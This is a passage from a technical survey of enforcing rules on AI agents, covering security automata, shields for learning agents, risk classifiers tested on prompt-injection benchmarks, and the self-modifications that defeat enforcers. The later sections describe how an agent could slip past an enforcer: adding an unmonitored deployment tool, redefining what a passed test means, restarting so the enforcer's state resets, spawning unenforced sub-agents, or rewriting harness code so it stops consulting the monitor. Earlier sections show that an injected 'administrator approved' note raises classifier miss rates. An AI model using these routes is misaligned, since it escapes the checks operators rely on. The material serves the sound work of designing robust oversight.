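- Monitors with access to the program's text can enforce strictly more. Rule A illustrates why. No analysis can determine for every possible program whether it will ever deploy untested code, but an enforcer only has to examine the next event.
- The power of program rewriting, which changes the program before it runs, for instance by inserting checks, does not match any class in the arithmetic hierarchy. This hierarchy is the standard ranking of problems by how far they lie beyond what a program can decide.

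Rewriting is also harder to define than monitoring. As Schneider observes, the new program must be equivalent to the old one except where it cuts off violating runs, so any claim about rewriting depends on what counts as equivalent.

### When actions are irreversible

When an agent sends emails and moves money, the systems it acts on cannot wait while an enforcer buffers its actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, preprint, July 2026) develops a theory of enforcers for such agents. The enforcer must allow, block or replace each proposed action before it takes effect, because the action cannot be undone afterward. Ray's transparency condition applies at every step, so the enforcer may not even delay an action that belongs to a compliant trace.

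By Ray's Theorem 1, such an enforcer exists for a rule that permits at least one trace if and only if the rule is a safety property and a machine of the kind that runs the enforcer can recognise which finite traces have not yet broken it. If both conditions hold, the enforcer runs that machine and blocks any action that would break the rule.

For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some violating trace has no bad prefix, so every finite prefix of it can be extended to a compliant trace. Let the agent propose this violating trace one action at a time. At each step, the actions so far and the proposed action together begin some compliant trace, on which the enforcer would have to allow that action. Its decision depends only on the history and the proposed action, which are the same in both traces, so it allows the action here too. It therefore allows the whole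 violating trace.

The payment rule shows the difference from edit automata. If the agent proposes `pay`, the enforcer has to allow it, because `pay` followed by `confirm` complies with the rule. If the confirmation never comes, the agent has already paid. Substituting other actions or making random choices does not make more rules enforceable, though a good substitute can make a block less disruptive.

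The result agrees with what Bauer, Ligatti and Walker found for enforcers that cannot delay compliant actions. Ray extends it to infinite runs and to actions that carry data such as recipients and amounts. But the theorem assumes that the enforcer can block any event the rule concerns, so it does not solve the problem of clock ticks, which an enforcer cannot block.

### Rules that count

Operators often want an enforcer to count. In one of Ray's examples, an assistant may transfer at most a fixed amount to each recipient per day. The enforcer keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and blocks any transfer that would take the total over the cap. It has to get the day from a trusted clock.

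Enforcing a rule like this takes one check per action, but checking the rule itself for mistakes can be impossible. Ray considers the most basic check, whether a rule forbids anything at all. This check could catch a typing error that keeps a rule from ever blocking an action.

The check is undecidable if the rule's machine has two counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation, so we can turn any program into a rule. Each `tick` event runs one step of the program, and the rule is broken when the program halts. The rule therefore forbids something exactly when the program eventually halts, which no general method can determine. An enforcer can still apply the rule, because it only has to simulate the next step.

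The check becomes decidable, again with polynomial memory, if counters can only go up and the rule compares them only with fixed numbers. Two simplifications make this possible. If the largest number in the comparisons is 100, all values above 100 have the same effect, so the analysis can stop counting at 101. If a run breaks the cap for one recipient, the transfers to that recipient would break it on their own, so the analysis needs to follow only one recipient. Rules restricted in this way can still express spending caps, rate limits, "log in before access" and "send nothing after the user revokes permission".

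### When a classifier decides what breaks the rule

The theorem also assumes that every question in the rule gets a correct answer. This is reasonable when the question is whether a transfer exceeds the cap, but not when it is whether an email contains personal data. In practice, a classifier, often another language model, scores each proposed action for risk, and the enforcer blocks actions whose score reaches a threshold.

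Such an enforcer makes two kinds of error: it misses some violations and blocks some compliant actions. Lowering the threshold reduces the misses but increases the false blocks. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the lowest rate of false blocks that any rule using the same information can achieve for a given rate of misses. Reducing false blocks below that rate without missing more violations requires better information.

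The chance of a miss also grows with the number of attempts. If a classifier misses each violation independently with probability β, the chance that at least one of H attempted violations gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. With β at 5 percent and 20 attempts, that chance is about 64 percent.

Ray shows how to choose a threshold that keeps the average chance of an unsafe run below a chosen target. The operator collects examples of violations, scores them, and sets the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. The guarantee holds if later violations resemble the examples. For a target of 5 percent, the method needs at least 19 labelled violations when a run has a single action, and the basic version needs 399 when a run has 20 actions. With fewer, the method meets the target only by setting the threshold so low that the enforcer blocks everything.

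Ray tested 23 classifiers on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Of these, 97 were legitimate user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray repeatedly split the instructions in half, using one half to choose the threshold and the other to test it. At a target of 5 percent, the method made all 23 classifiers block everything. At 10 percent, Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of legitimate instructions. The classifiers received the instructions without the surrounding conversation, so these figures may not match their performance on real tool calls.

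Another test suggests that the surrounding conversation can matter a great deal. Ray constructed 123 pairs with identical actions and text that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A classifier that ignored the source would rank half the pairs correctly. A model with 3 billion parameters ranked 56 percent correctly, and one with 7 billion ranked 97 percent.

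The guarantee also fails if an attacker makes violations look unlike the examples. Ray tested 11 of the classifiers by adding a 16-token note to their input that claimed an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate clearly rose for eight of them, by 20 to 60 percentage points. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 23 to 80 percent. The evidence for the other three was inconclusive. A spending cap is not vulnerable to this attack, because its enforcer checks only the amount.

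### How blocking changes what the agent does next

Even accurate error rates may not predict how an enforcer will perform, because an agent can respond to a blocked action by trying something else. Ray proves this with two hypothetical agents that each propose two actions, and a classifier that gives every action the same score. Suppose each agent's first action is a violation half the time, and its second is always harmless if the enforcer allows the first. The agents differ only in what they propose after a block, when one proposes a harmless action and the other proposes a violation half the time.

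To prevent every violation, the enforcer has to block the first action of both agents. It then has to block the second agent again, but not the first. On average, it blocks 0.5 harmless actions per run for the first agent and 1 for the second. No amount of data from runs without the enforcer could reveal this difference, because the two agents behave identically in those runs.

An enforcer can block fewer harmless actions if it keeps a record of its own blocks. In another small model, where a blocked agent tries again, Ray calculated the fewest harmless actions that different enforcers could block per run, on average, while keeping the chance of an unsafe run at or below 5 percent. The minimum was 0.55 for an enforcer with a record of earlier scores and decisions, 0.86 for one that used only the current score and the time, and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold.

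Ray then tested real enforcers on a running agent, a model with 7 billion parameters that carried out AgentDojo tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. Each condition had 949 runs.

| Enforcer's classifier | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Tool calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters, threshold 0.5 | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% | 78% |
| 7 billion parameters, threshold 0.7 | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% | 12% |

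The reduction with the 7-billion-parameter classifier was not statistically significant. The two classifiers used different thresholds, so the table does not show that the smaller model classifies better. Ray also notes that the agent completes fewer tasks and falls for fewer attacks than a leading model would, so the absolute rates may not apply to stronger agents.

Rerunning 389 cases with and without each enforcer confirmed that blocking an action changes the agent's later behaviour. With the 3-billion-parameter classifier, 34 attacks succeeded only without the enforcer, but 5 succeeded only with it. In those five cases, blocking one action had led the agent into a different attack. With the 7-billion-parameter classifier, the numbers were 29 and 22, so the enforcer prevented only seven more successful attacks than it caused.

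The fall from 45 attacks to 4 doesn't by itself show that the enforcer was selective, because one that blocked every call would have reduced attacks to zero. Heavy blocking also reduced task completion more in some settings than in others. In banking, the 3-billion-parameter classifier blocked 91 percent of calls, but the share of completed tasks fell only from 38.2 to 37.5 percent. In office work, the same classifier blocked 85 percent of calls and the share fell from 26.4 to 16.3 percent, although no attack succeeded in any of the 560 runs even without an enforcer.

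## How does a shield keep a learning agent within a rule?

Water keeps flowing after a tank's controller is halted, whereas a halted coding agent's code stays as it is. The tank's enforcer therefore has to intervene while a legal action is still available, which may be well before the agent proposes an illegal one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. A shield uses its model of the environment to calculate how early to intervene.

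*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed the first shields, for systems that continually respond to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually adjusts its policy, its way of choosing an action in each situation. Such an agent learns partly from its mistakes, so without a shield it may break a rule many times before learning to follow it, and may never learn to follow it every time.

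### Building a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield in five steps:

1. *Turn the rule into an automaton.* The rule has to be a safety property. Like the monitor for rule A, the automaton reads events and enters an error state when the agent breaks the rule.
2. *Model the environment.* The model is a second automaton, which describes what the environment might do after each action. It can leave out anything that has no bearing on the rule, and it needs no probabilities, but it has to allow everything that the real environment can do.
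3. *Combine the two automata into a game.* Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the model. The environment chooses any observation that the model allows, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the rule automaton enters its error state.
4. *Remove the losing states.* First remove every state in which the agent has broken the rule. Then remove every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state, and repeat until a round removes nothing. The states that remain form the winning region.
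5. *Allow only the actions that keep the game in the winning region*, whatever the environment does next.

The removal always ends, because the game has finitely many states.

In a simple example, the water level in a tank must stay between 1 and 5. When the valve switches, it must hold its new position for two steps, including the step in which it switches. An open valve adds 1 to the level at each step, and a closed valve removes 1. A state of the game consists of the level, the valve's position, and whether the valve is free to switch or held for one more step. This gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 legal states.

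Two of these states are lost. If the level is 1 and the valve is closed and held, opening it breaks the holding rule and leaving it closed takes the level to 0. If the level is 5 and the valve is open and held, the agent must either break the holding rule or let the level reach 6. Once these two states are removed, each of the remaining 18 still has at least one good action, so the next round removes nothing.

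The shield now has to forbid the legal actions that lead to the two removed states. Suppose the level is 2 and the valve is open and free to switch. Closing it lowers the level to 1, which is legal, but the valve then has to stay closed for another step, and the level falls to 0. The shield therefore forbids closing the valve at level 2. By symmetry, it forbids opening a closed valve at level 4. The table shows which positions the shield allows for the next step when the valve is free to switch.

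| Level | Valve now open | Valve now closed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | closed | closed |
| 4 | open or closed | closed |
| 3 | open or closed | open or closed |
| 2 | open | open or closed |
| 1 | open | open |

Each action in this game has only one possible result, so the environment has no choices. Suppose instead that the level falls by either 1 or 2 at each step while the valve is closed. If the agent closes the valve at level 4, the level could fall to 2 and, one step later, to 0. Closing it at level 5 is still safe, because two steps take the level no lower than 1. The shield for this tank therefore allows the agent to close an open valve only at level 5, even if the level nearly always falls by 1.

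Alshiekh and colleagues describe a tank that holds 100 litres. When its valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each new position for three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at maximum inflow and with no outflow, the tank could gain 6 litres before the valve can close again.

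### What the shield guarantees

For every policy that the agent might follow, every trace of the shielded agent satisfies the rule, and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, provided that:

- the model allows everything that the real environment does;
- the run starts in the winning region;
- the shield receives correct observations, and every action passes through it before taking effect, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation.

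The proof that the agent never breaks the rule follows the shield's construction. The run starts in the winning region, where every state has at least one action that keeps the game in the region whatever the environment does. The shield allows only such actions, so the run never leaves the region, which contains no state in which the agent has broken the rule.

The guarantee covers every policy because the shield's construction does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions. The same shield works for an untrained agent acting at random, one halfway through training, and one trying to break the rule. It also works for an agent that rewrites its policy during a run, as long as the rewrite changes nothing else.

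Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and all the observations so far, that action would have a positive probability of leading to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. They construct this environment by giving every continuation that the model allows a positive probability. The real environment may be different, so a shield that is as permissive as its model allows can still block many harmless actions.

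### Before or after the agent's choice

Before the agent chooses an action, a preemptive shield gives it a list of the safe ones. For the coding agent, this could mean leaving the deployment tool out of the prompt until the tests pass. The agent then learns as if the unsafe actions did not exist. Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning algorithms that normally converge still converge with a shield, if the agent can observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the tank example, the agent has to know whether the valve is held.

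A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses an action. It lets a safe action through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one. It also works for an agent that has finished learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

If the agent is still learning, however, the designer has to decide what it should learn when the shield replaces an action. The training procedure can penalise the action that the agent proposed, which discourages the agent from proposing it again but doesn't guarantee that it will stop. Or the procedure can credit the proposed action with the reward that the replacement earned. The agent may then keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, because the procedure doesn't penalise them. With both methods, the shield has to stay in place after training.

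The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield chooses an action that is not on the list. A ranking leaves more of the decision to the agent and lets it learn about several actions in one step.

A single correction may not be enough. Bloem and colleagues studied shields that have to stop correcting a system within k steps of its error. They found that no finite k works for some rules, even though a correctly designed system could follow those rules. In their example, the shield has to choose between two corrections at the first step. Whichever it chooses, the system can continue in a way that requires corrections for longer than any limit set in advance.

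### The first experiments with learning agents

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings that are small by current standards. Computing a shield took at most two seconds in each setting for which they report a time.

- *Grid worlds.* A robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order. On a 9 × 9 grid, it had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. On a 15 × 9 grid, it had to avoid walls and a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. On the larger grid, only a robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones found the best path.
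- *A car.* A neural network learned to drive clockwise around a block. The shield received only a signal showing which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. Without the shield, the car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. With it, the car never crashed and learned faster.
- *Seaquest.* In this Atari game, a submarine collects divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The rule also forbade surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The shielded agent never broke the rule, and its score was about the same as without a shield.
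- *The water tank.* The agent had to keep the 100-litre tank within its limits while using little energy. Two standard learning algorithms found the best policy with and without a shield, but found it much sooner with one.

No violations occurred, which confirms that the shields worked as designed, but the guarantee already implied this wherever the models were correct. The experiments were more informative about learning, because a shield could have slowed it by preventing the agent from exploring. In these settings, the shields usually sped learning up.

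The tests did not measure how well a shield works when its observations are poor. In Seaquest, for example, the agent learned from images of the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. The models of the grid worlds were also exact.

### When every action carries some risk

The winning region may be empty if the environment includes other agents that could do almost anything. For instance, a robot in a factory corridor may be unable to rule out a collision if another robot might turn towards it at any moment. A shield that allows only actions guaranteed to be safe would then reject every action, even if collisions were very unlikely.

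Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use probabilities. Their model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. For each action a, the shield considers v(a), the lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule within the next k steps if the agent takes that action first. If v\* is the lowest of these values among the available actions, the shield allows a when

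δ · v(a) ≤ v\*

where δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions that are up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 1 percent, the limit is 2 percent. If the safest action has a risk of 40 percent, the limit is 80 percent. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. If some action has no risk at all, any δ above 0 rules out every action that has some.

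The safest action always passes this test, so the agent has at least one option. The designer can also set an absolute limit, such as 1 percent, and let the shield fall back on the safest action when no action meets the limit.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shields on the arcade game PAC-MAN and on service robots. They report that shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

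These shields work in risky environments, but they offer a weaker guarantee. The value v(a) assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after its next action, which a learning agent may not do. It also covers only k steps, and small risks add up over a long run. Looking further ahead does not necessarily help, because the probability of an eventual violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the model accumulate.

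*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall) presents a shielding method with strict safety guarantees during and after training, but the designer must already know how the safety-relevant part of the environment behaves.

### Computing the shield during the run

A shield computed in advance has to cover every combination of state and action, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of things in the model. In one of Jansen and colleagues' experiments, computing a shield that looked ten steps ahead took about six hours on an ordinary laptop.

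*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes how to compute only the part of a shield the agent will need next. A robot in a corridor, for example, has no decision to make until it reaches the next junction. While it travels, the shield works out which states could arise there, including possible movements of other agents, and calculates the risk of each action. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the actions that are too risky.

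This method was tested on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which the agent's snake violates the rule if it hits the other snake or its own body. When the shield looked up to 17 steps ahead, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below one second, but the slowest computation took about three seconds. The time grew exponentially with the number of steps. The method has no upper limit on computing time, so it suits only agents that can wait for the shield to finish.

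Könighofer and colleagues also tested what happens when someone removes the shield after training. They trained four versions of an agent to play aggressively by cutting off the other snake. Two received a penalty for every action the shield blocked. Each version then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield that had a 1 percent risk limit.

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
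|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| 1 percent risk limit | 698 | 906 |
| 1 percent limit, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| 50 percent limit, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield, all four versions performed about equally well and lost no games to collisions. Without it, the three versions that had trained behind a shield won fewer games and collided more often than the version that had never had one. The shield had prevented the mistakes they could have learned from. Penalties for blocked actions closed only part of the gap, perhaps because the collisions those actions might lead to were several steps away, which made the connection harder to learn.

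An agent trained behind a shield can be more dangerous once the shield is removed than an agent that never had one. Its good record during training is weak evidence that its own policy is safe, because the shield prevented the violations.

### Rules over numbers

Most shields work with statements that are either true or false, such as "the valve is open". If a rule concerns numbers, the designer has to divide them into ranges by hand, as Alshiekh and colleagues did with the water level. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) automates this step, so that a rule can compare numbers directly.

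In their example, the environment supplies a number x at each step and the agent responds with a number y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is at least 10, the current y may not exceed x. Suppose the environment supplies 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the agent proposes 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four responses comply. At the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because the current x is 10. The only whole number that meets both conditions is 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10.

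The method first translates the rule into one about statements that are either true or false, and tracks which combinations of them are possible. It then builds the shield in one of two ways. Computing the whole winning region gives the agent the most freedom but takes longer. Computing a single winning strategy is faster, but the shield then blocks some safe responses because it corrects any response that makes different statements true than the strategy's response would. The shield can also choose the safe number closest to the one the agent proposed.

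On 13 rules from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, the new shields took 0.157 milliseconds on average to produce a number, compared with 0.557 for the older method. The guarantee again holds for any agent, but the method works only with kinds of arithmetic for which a program can decide certain basic questions, and only for rules that some agent could keep whatever numbers the environment supplies.

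### Rules that change during the run

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building doesn't know in advance which places it has to avoid. Each obstacle it discovers changes the rule, and a shield built for the old rule may let the robot hit the new obstacle. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for rules that forbid a set of places.

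In the coarsest version of Corsi and colleagues' experiment, the robot's surroundings form a grid of 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. They prepare one shield per cell, because preparing one for every arrangement of obstacles would mean computing 2^400 shields. When the robot detects obstacles, the program combines the shields for the cells that contain them and allows only the actions that all of those shields allow.

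Combining shields can create dead ends. If one shield allows only a left turn at some point and another allows only a right turn, the agent has no allowed action. The program therefore removes losing states again, this time from the combined shield. This is faster than starting again from the full model because the individual shields have already ruled out many actions.

The robot also has to switch shields safely as it moves, even though it can't detect obstacles beyond the range of its sensors. Each shield therefore treats everything out of range as an obstacle. If the next shield has no safe action for the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the old shield, which still has one because its safe actions never depended on unseen space being clear. This reasoning holds only if the obstacles do not move.

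Preparing the shields took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how finely the grid divided the space. Updating a shield during the run took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, up to five times faster than computing a new one. Some updates would still be too slow for a robot that keeps moving, because in the model the robot makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. The robots never hit anything but sometimes got stuck, which does not violate a safety property.

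### When the model is wrong or no safe action exists

Suppose the designer builds the shield for the small tank on the assumption that the tank loses 1 per step while the valve is closed, but the real tank sometimes loses 2. At level 3, the shield allows the agent to close the valve. If the level then falls to 1, the valve has to stay closed for another step and the tank runs dry. The shield worked as designed, and a better policy might not have helped, because the shield had classified the action as safe.

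The shield's behaviour after such a surprise depends on how the designer treats observations that the model rules out. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, any such observation moves the game to a "paradise state", in which the agent has permanently won. This makes sense when computing the shield, which only has to work in environments that fit the model. During a run, however, every action from the paradise state counts as winning, so the shield no longer blocks any action.

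A designer can use a monitor to detect this failure, because the model is itself an automaton for a safety property. The monitor reports the first observation that contradicts the model. If the other conditions of the guarantee hold, this report comes no later than any violation of the rule, but it may come too late to prevent one. In the leaking tank, the monitor would raise the alarm when the level fell from 3 to 1, and by then the agent would have no legal action left.

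One remedy is to include more possibilities in the model, as in the earlier version of the tank where a closed valve removes 1 or 2. That shield would have prevented the failure, but it allows the agent to close an open valve only at level 5. Another remedy is to correct the model during the run. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Pranger and colleagues in which a program updates the model's probabilities from observations and periodically computes a new shield. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns the shield's model from experience. Until such a model includes enough data from the environment, its shield can make the same mistake as one with a wrong model. Alshiekh and colleagues regard the need for a model as the main drawback of shields but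 consider it unavoidable, because whether an action is safe depends on what happens next.

Even a correct model may leave no safe action. If the level could fall by 1, 2 or 3 per step with the valve closed, closing it at level 5 could take the level to 2 and then below zero. Leaving it open would make the tank overflow. Level 5 with an open valve therefore has no safe action. Neither does level 4, where the agent can only move up to level 5 or take the same risk from a lower level. Ruling out states in this way eventually leaves none, so no shield can guarantee the rule for this tank.

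The designer learns this before the agent starts, and has to change the rule, the equipment or the standard of safety. Dropping the requirement to hold each valve position for two steps would be enough here. The agent could then close the valve for one step at level 5, which leaves the level at 2 or higher, and reopen it. But this would increase wear on the valve, which the requirement was there to limit. A probabilistic shield would keep the requirement and choose the least risky action at each step, but the tank could still run dry.

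## Which self-modifications break the guarantee?

A shield's guarantee covers every policy the agent might follow, so it still holds after any change that affects only the agent's weights or prompts. If the coding agent retrains itself and starts proposing a deployment after every edit, the enforcer for rule A still refuses untested deployments, though the agent may get less done.

Other changes can break the guarantee by affecting something it depends on, even if the agent still chooses its actions exactly as before. A new tool or a faster test suite can be enough, even if the agent isn't trying to escape the rule.

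### Five assumptions

An enforcer keeps an agent within a rule only as long as all of the following hold:

1. *Complete mediation.* Every action that the rule is about passes through the enforcer before it takes effect.
2. *Truthful event labelling.* Each event means what the author of the rule took it to mean.
3. *A model that covers the environment.* The environment does nothing that the model rules out.
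4. *Intact enforcer code.* The program that makes the decisions is the one that engineers installed.
5. *Intact enforcer memory.* The state that the enforcer has stored is the one that the events so far lead to.

Schneider requires that an enforcer's input correctly and completely describe what the program does, which covers mediation and labelling. He also requires that the program be unable to write to the automaton, which covers the enforcer's code and memory.

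The environment model matters only to an enforcer that has to look ahead. The enforcer for rule A doesn't need to look ahead, because it can wait until the agent attempts an untested deployment and then refuse it. The shield for the small water tank does, and its designers assumed that the valve holds each new position for two steps. Suppose the agent installs new control software that lengthens the hold to three steps to reduce wear. At level 3, the shield still allows the agent to close the valve. The level then falls to 2, 1 and 0, because the valve cannot reopen in time. The shield's code, memory and observations are still correct, but it fails because its model describes the valve's old behavior.

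An enforcer can lose its state without anyone editing it. In Schneider's construction, each new run of the program starts with a fresh copy of the automaton in its initial state. This is harmless for rule A, whose initial state is "untested", because an agent that restarts has to run its tests again. But the automaton for "no `Send` after a `FileRead`" starts in the state that allows `Send`. If an agent reads a file, updates itself and restarts, the fresh automaton has no record of the read, although the agent's notes may still contain text from the file. A spending cap has the same problem if the running total returns to zero. An agent that installs new versions of itself restarts often, so the enforcer's state has to outlast the agent's process and be stored outside the agent's write perimeter.

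Reducing an enforcer's overhead can add to what needs protection. Schneider suggests not forwarding events that would leave the automaton's state unchanged. For rule A, this means forwarding only edits in the "tested" state, and only passed tests and attempted deployments in the "untested" state. Reviews never need forwarding. The filter that selects events is then part of the enforcer, so an agent can disable the enforcer by corrupting the filter, without touching the automaton.

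### Rule A under four changes

The table lists four changes that the coding agent might make to itself, and what each does to the enforcer for rule A.

| Change | What the enforcer receives | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Every action, correctly labelled | None |
| New tool with the effect of `deploy` | Everything except uses of the new tool | Complete mediation |
| New test runner | Every action, but `test_pass` has a new meaning | Truthful labelling |
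| New code for passing actions to the enforcer | Nothing | Complete mediation |

Retraining does not break the guarantee, but Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that this kind of control is too narrow. They accept that hard limits on actions are often the safest local defence, but argue that self-modification does not preserve control, because the agent can change the mechanisms that interpret, route and comply with the limits. In their view, a safe agent must also remain teachable, so that after any permitted change to itself, corrections still change its behaviour in general, not just in one case.

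Wang and colleagues illustrate the worry with a small experiment, which they call a toy study. They stopped training one classifier at a fixed budget of updates and trained another well past it. The two reached almost the same accuracy, 91.7 and 91.5 percent. When both then received the same corrective training, the first improved by 0.0050 on held-out data and the second by 0.0044. The reported uncertainties, 0.0039 and 0.0033, are several times larger than the difference between these improvements.

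Their point about routing is correct, as the other changes in the table show. Their point about teachability concerns a different requirement, that the agent "can always still be corrected". An enforcer for rule A never protected that requirement, because an agent could become almost impossible to teach and still never deploy untested code.

Now suppose the agent writes a tool that publishes code to the server. The tool does the same thing as `deploy`, but the labelling software predates it and has no event for it. When the agent edits the code and then uses the tool, the enforcer receives only `edit`. The enforcer is in the "untested" state and would refuse a `deploy`, but it never receives one. Mediation is no longer complete, although every older component still works as before.

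Schneider describes the same difficulty for programs that never change. The automaton for "no `Send` after a `FileRead`" captures the intended rule only if nothing can send a message without producing a `Send`. A system may have many ways of sending messages, some of them well hidden, and the definition of `Send` has to include them all. Engineers can search a fixed program for them once, but an agent that makes its own tools can add new ones, so the search may have to be repeated each time it makes a tool.

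Wei and colleagues recommend that an agent should not gain authority by creating a capability. If the server accepts deployments only with a credential that the enforcer holds, the agent's new tool fails until somebody adds an event for it. The operator then has to list the servers that need protection rather than every route by which code might reach them. The list of servers is usually shorter and changes less often.

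The agent might also rewrite its test runner, the program that runs the tests and reports the result. Suppose the new runner saves time by running only the tests for changed files. `test_pass` used to mean that the whole suite had passed, but now it means only that the selected tests have. The agent edits a file, the runner reports success, the enforcer moves to "tested", and the deployment goes ahead, although one of the skipped tests would have failed. Every action went through the enforcer, and nobody tampered with its code or memory.

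Counting a change to the runner as an `edit` doesn't solve the problem, because the enforcer would move to "untested" and the new runner's first success would move it back. Checking the runner's interface doesn't help either, because the new runner reports results in the same format as the old one. Wei and colleagues warn that changing one part of a harness can alter the inputs and assumptions of unchanged parts, even when the interfaces are compatible.

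An operator can protect the meaning of `test_pass` by putting the runner and the tests outside the write perimeter. This is awkward for a coding agent, which is often supposed to write tests. One compromise is to make `test_pass` require passing every test in a fixed acceptance set that the agent cannot edit. The agent can then add its own tests without making the `test_pass` event easier to trigger.

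The remaining change is to the harness code that passes each requested action to the enforcer and waits for an answer. Suppose the agent reorganises this code for speed, and the new version no longer consults the enforcer. The enforcer's files would still match the originals, and its stored state would be correct for the events it had received. But it would receive no new events, so it would have nothing to refuse, and its reports would look the same as if the agent were idle.

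A second record can reveal this failure. If the server logs five deployments but the enforcer approved only three, the other two bypassed it. The same comparison would expose the new publishing tool but not the new test runner, because the enforcer approved every deployment in that case and the two records agree.

### Sub-agents and successors

Starting other agents is an ordinary function of a harness, and Wei and colleagues list delegation to sub-agents alongside memory and tools. If the coding agent starts a second agent as a separate process with no enforcer attached, mediation fails for everything the second agent does. Mediation also fails if a successor started this way replaces the original, because the enforcer is still attached to the old process, which may have stopped.

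In Schneider's construction, each new program gets its own copy of the automaton. Giving every new agent its own enforcer in this way closes the gap for some rules but not for rule A. For two agents working on the same code, the table compares separate enforcers with a single enforcer that receives both agents' events.

| Event | Agent 1's enforcer | Agent 2's enforcer | Single enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
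| Start | untested | untested | untested |
| Agent 2: `test_pass` | untested | tested | tested |
| Agent 1: `edit` | untested | tested | untested |
| Agent 2: `deploy` | untested | allows it | refuses it |

If agent 2 deploys code that agent 1 has changed since the last test, each agent's own trace complies with rule A, but the combined trace violates it. Separate enforcers are enough when all the events a rule mentions occur in one component, a condition Schneider gives for dividing enforcement among the machines of a network. They are also enough for "never sends data outside", because each forbidden transmission violates the rule regardless of what the other agents have done. Rule A relates one agent's edits to another agent's deployments, so its enforcers must share state.

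### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined a version of this problem in computers that the US Air Force wanted to share among users with different security clearances. Many of these users wrote their own programs, and a hostile user might write one that changed the operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls. Operating systems of the time had 100,000 instructions or more. Nobody could check all of that code, and most of it had unrestricted access to memory, so a flaw almost anywhere could expose everything.

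Anderson proposed building security around a reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what the user may access, and in what way. The mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

- *It is always invoked.* It applies to every program, including the operating system itself.
- *It is tamper-proof.* If anyone can alter it, by program or by hand, no certificate of its security is worth anything.
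- *It is small enough to verify.* Analysis and tests, exhaustive if necessary, must be able to show that it is correct.

The requirement that the monitor be "always invoked" is called complete mediation. The publishing tool, the reorganised harness and the unmonitored sub-agent all break it. Anderson also requires control over any program that runs on a user's behalf, which would include a sub-agent.

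To be tamper-proof, an enforcer needs its memory protected as carefully as its code. In Anderson's survey of hardware, the Burroughs 6700 computer used descriptors, small records of which parts of memory a program may use. Users' programs could reach some of these descriptors, so it was very hard to be sure that nobody had altered them. In an agent's harness, the list of permitted tools and destinations serves the same purpose. Anderson expected access permissions to change frequently, and therefore expected the protected core to include the programs that maintain them.

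The enforcer must be small so that it is easier to check, since even one that nobody can alter or avoid may implement the wrong rule. The state machine for rule A is easily small enough.

None of the three requirements covers event labelling, but this matters little in Anderson's setting. When a program asks to write to a protected part of memory, the monitor checks the same request that the hardware will carry out. `test_pass`, however, reports the result of another program's check on the code. Rule A is therefore meaningful only if the test runner and the software that recognises deployments are as correct and as well protected as the state machine. Since these include a long test suite and a parser for shell commands, the part of the system that needs checking is far larger than the three-state machine alone.

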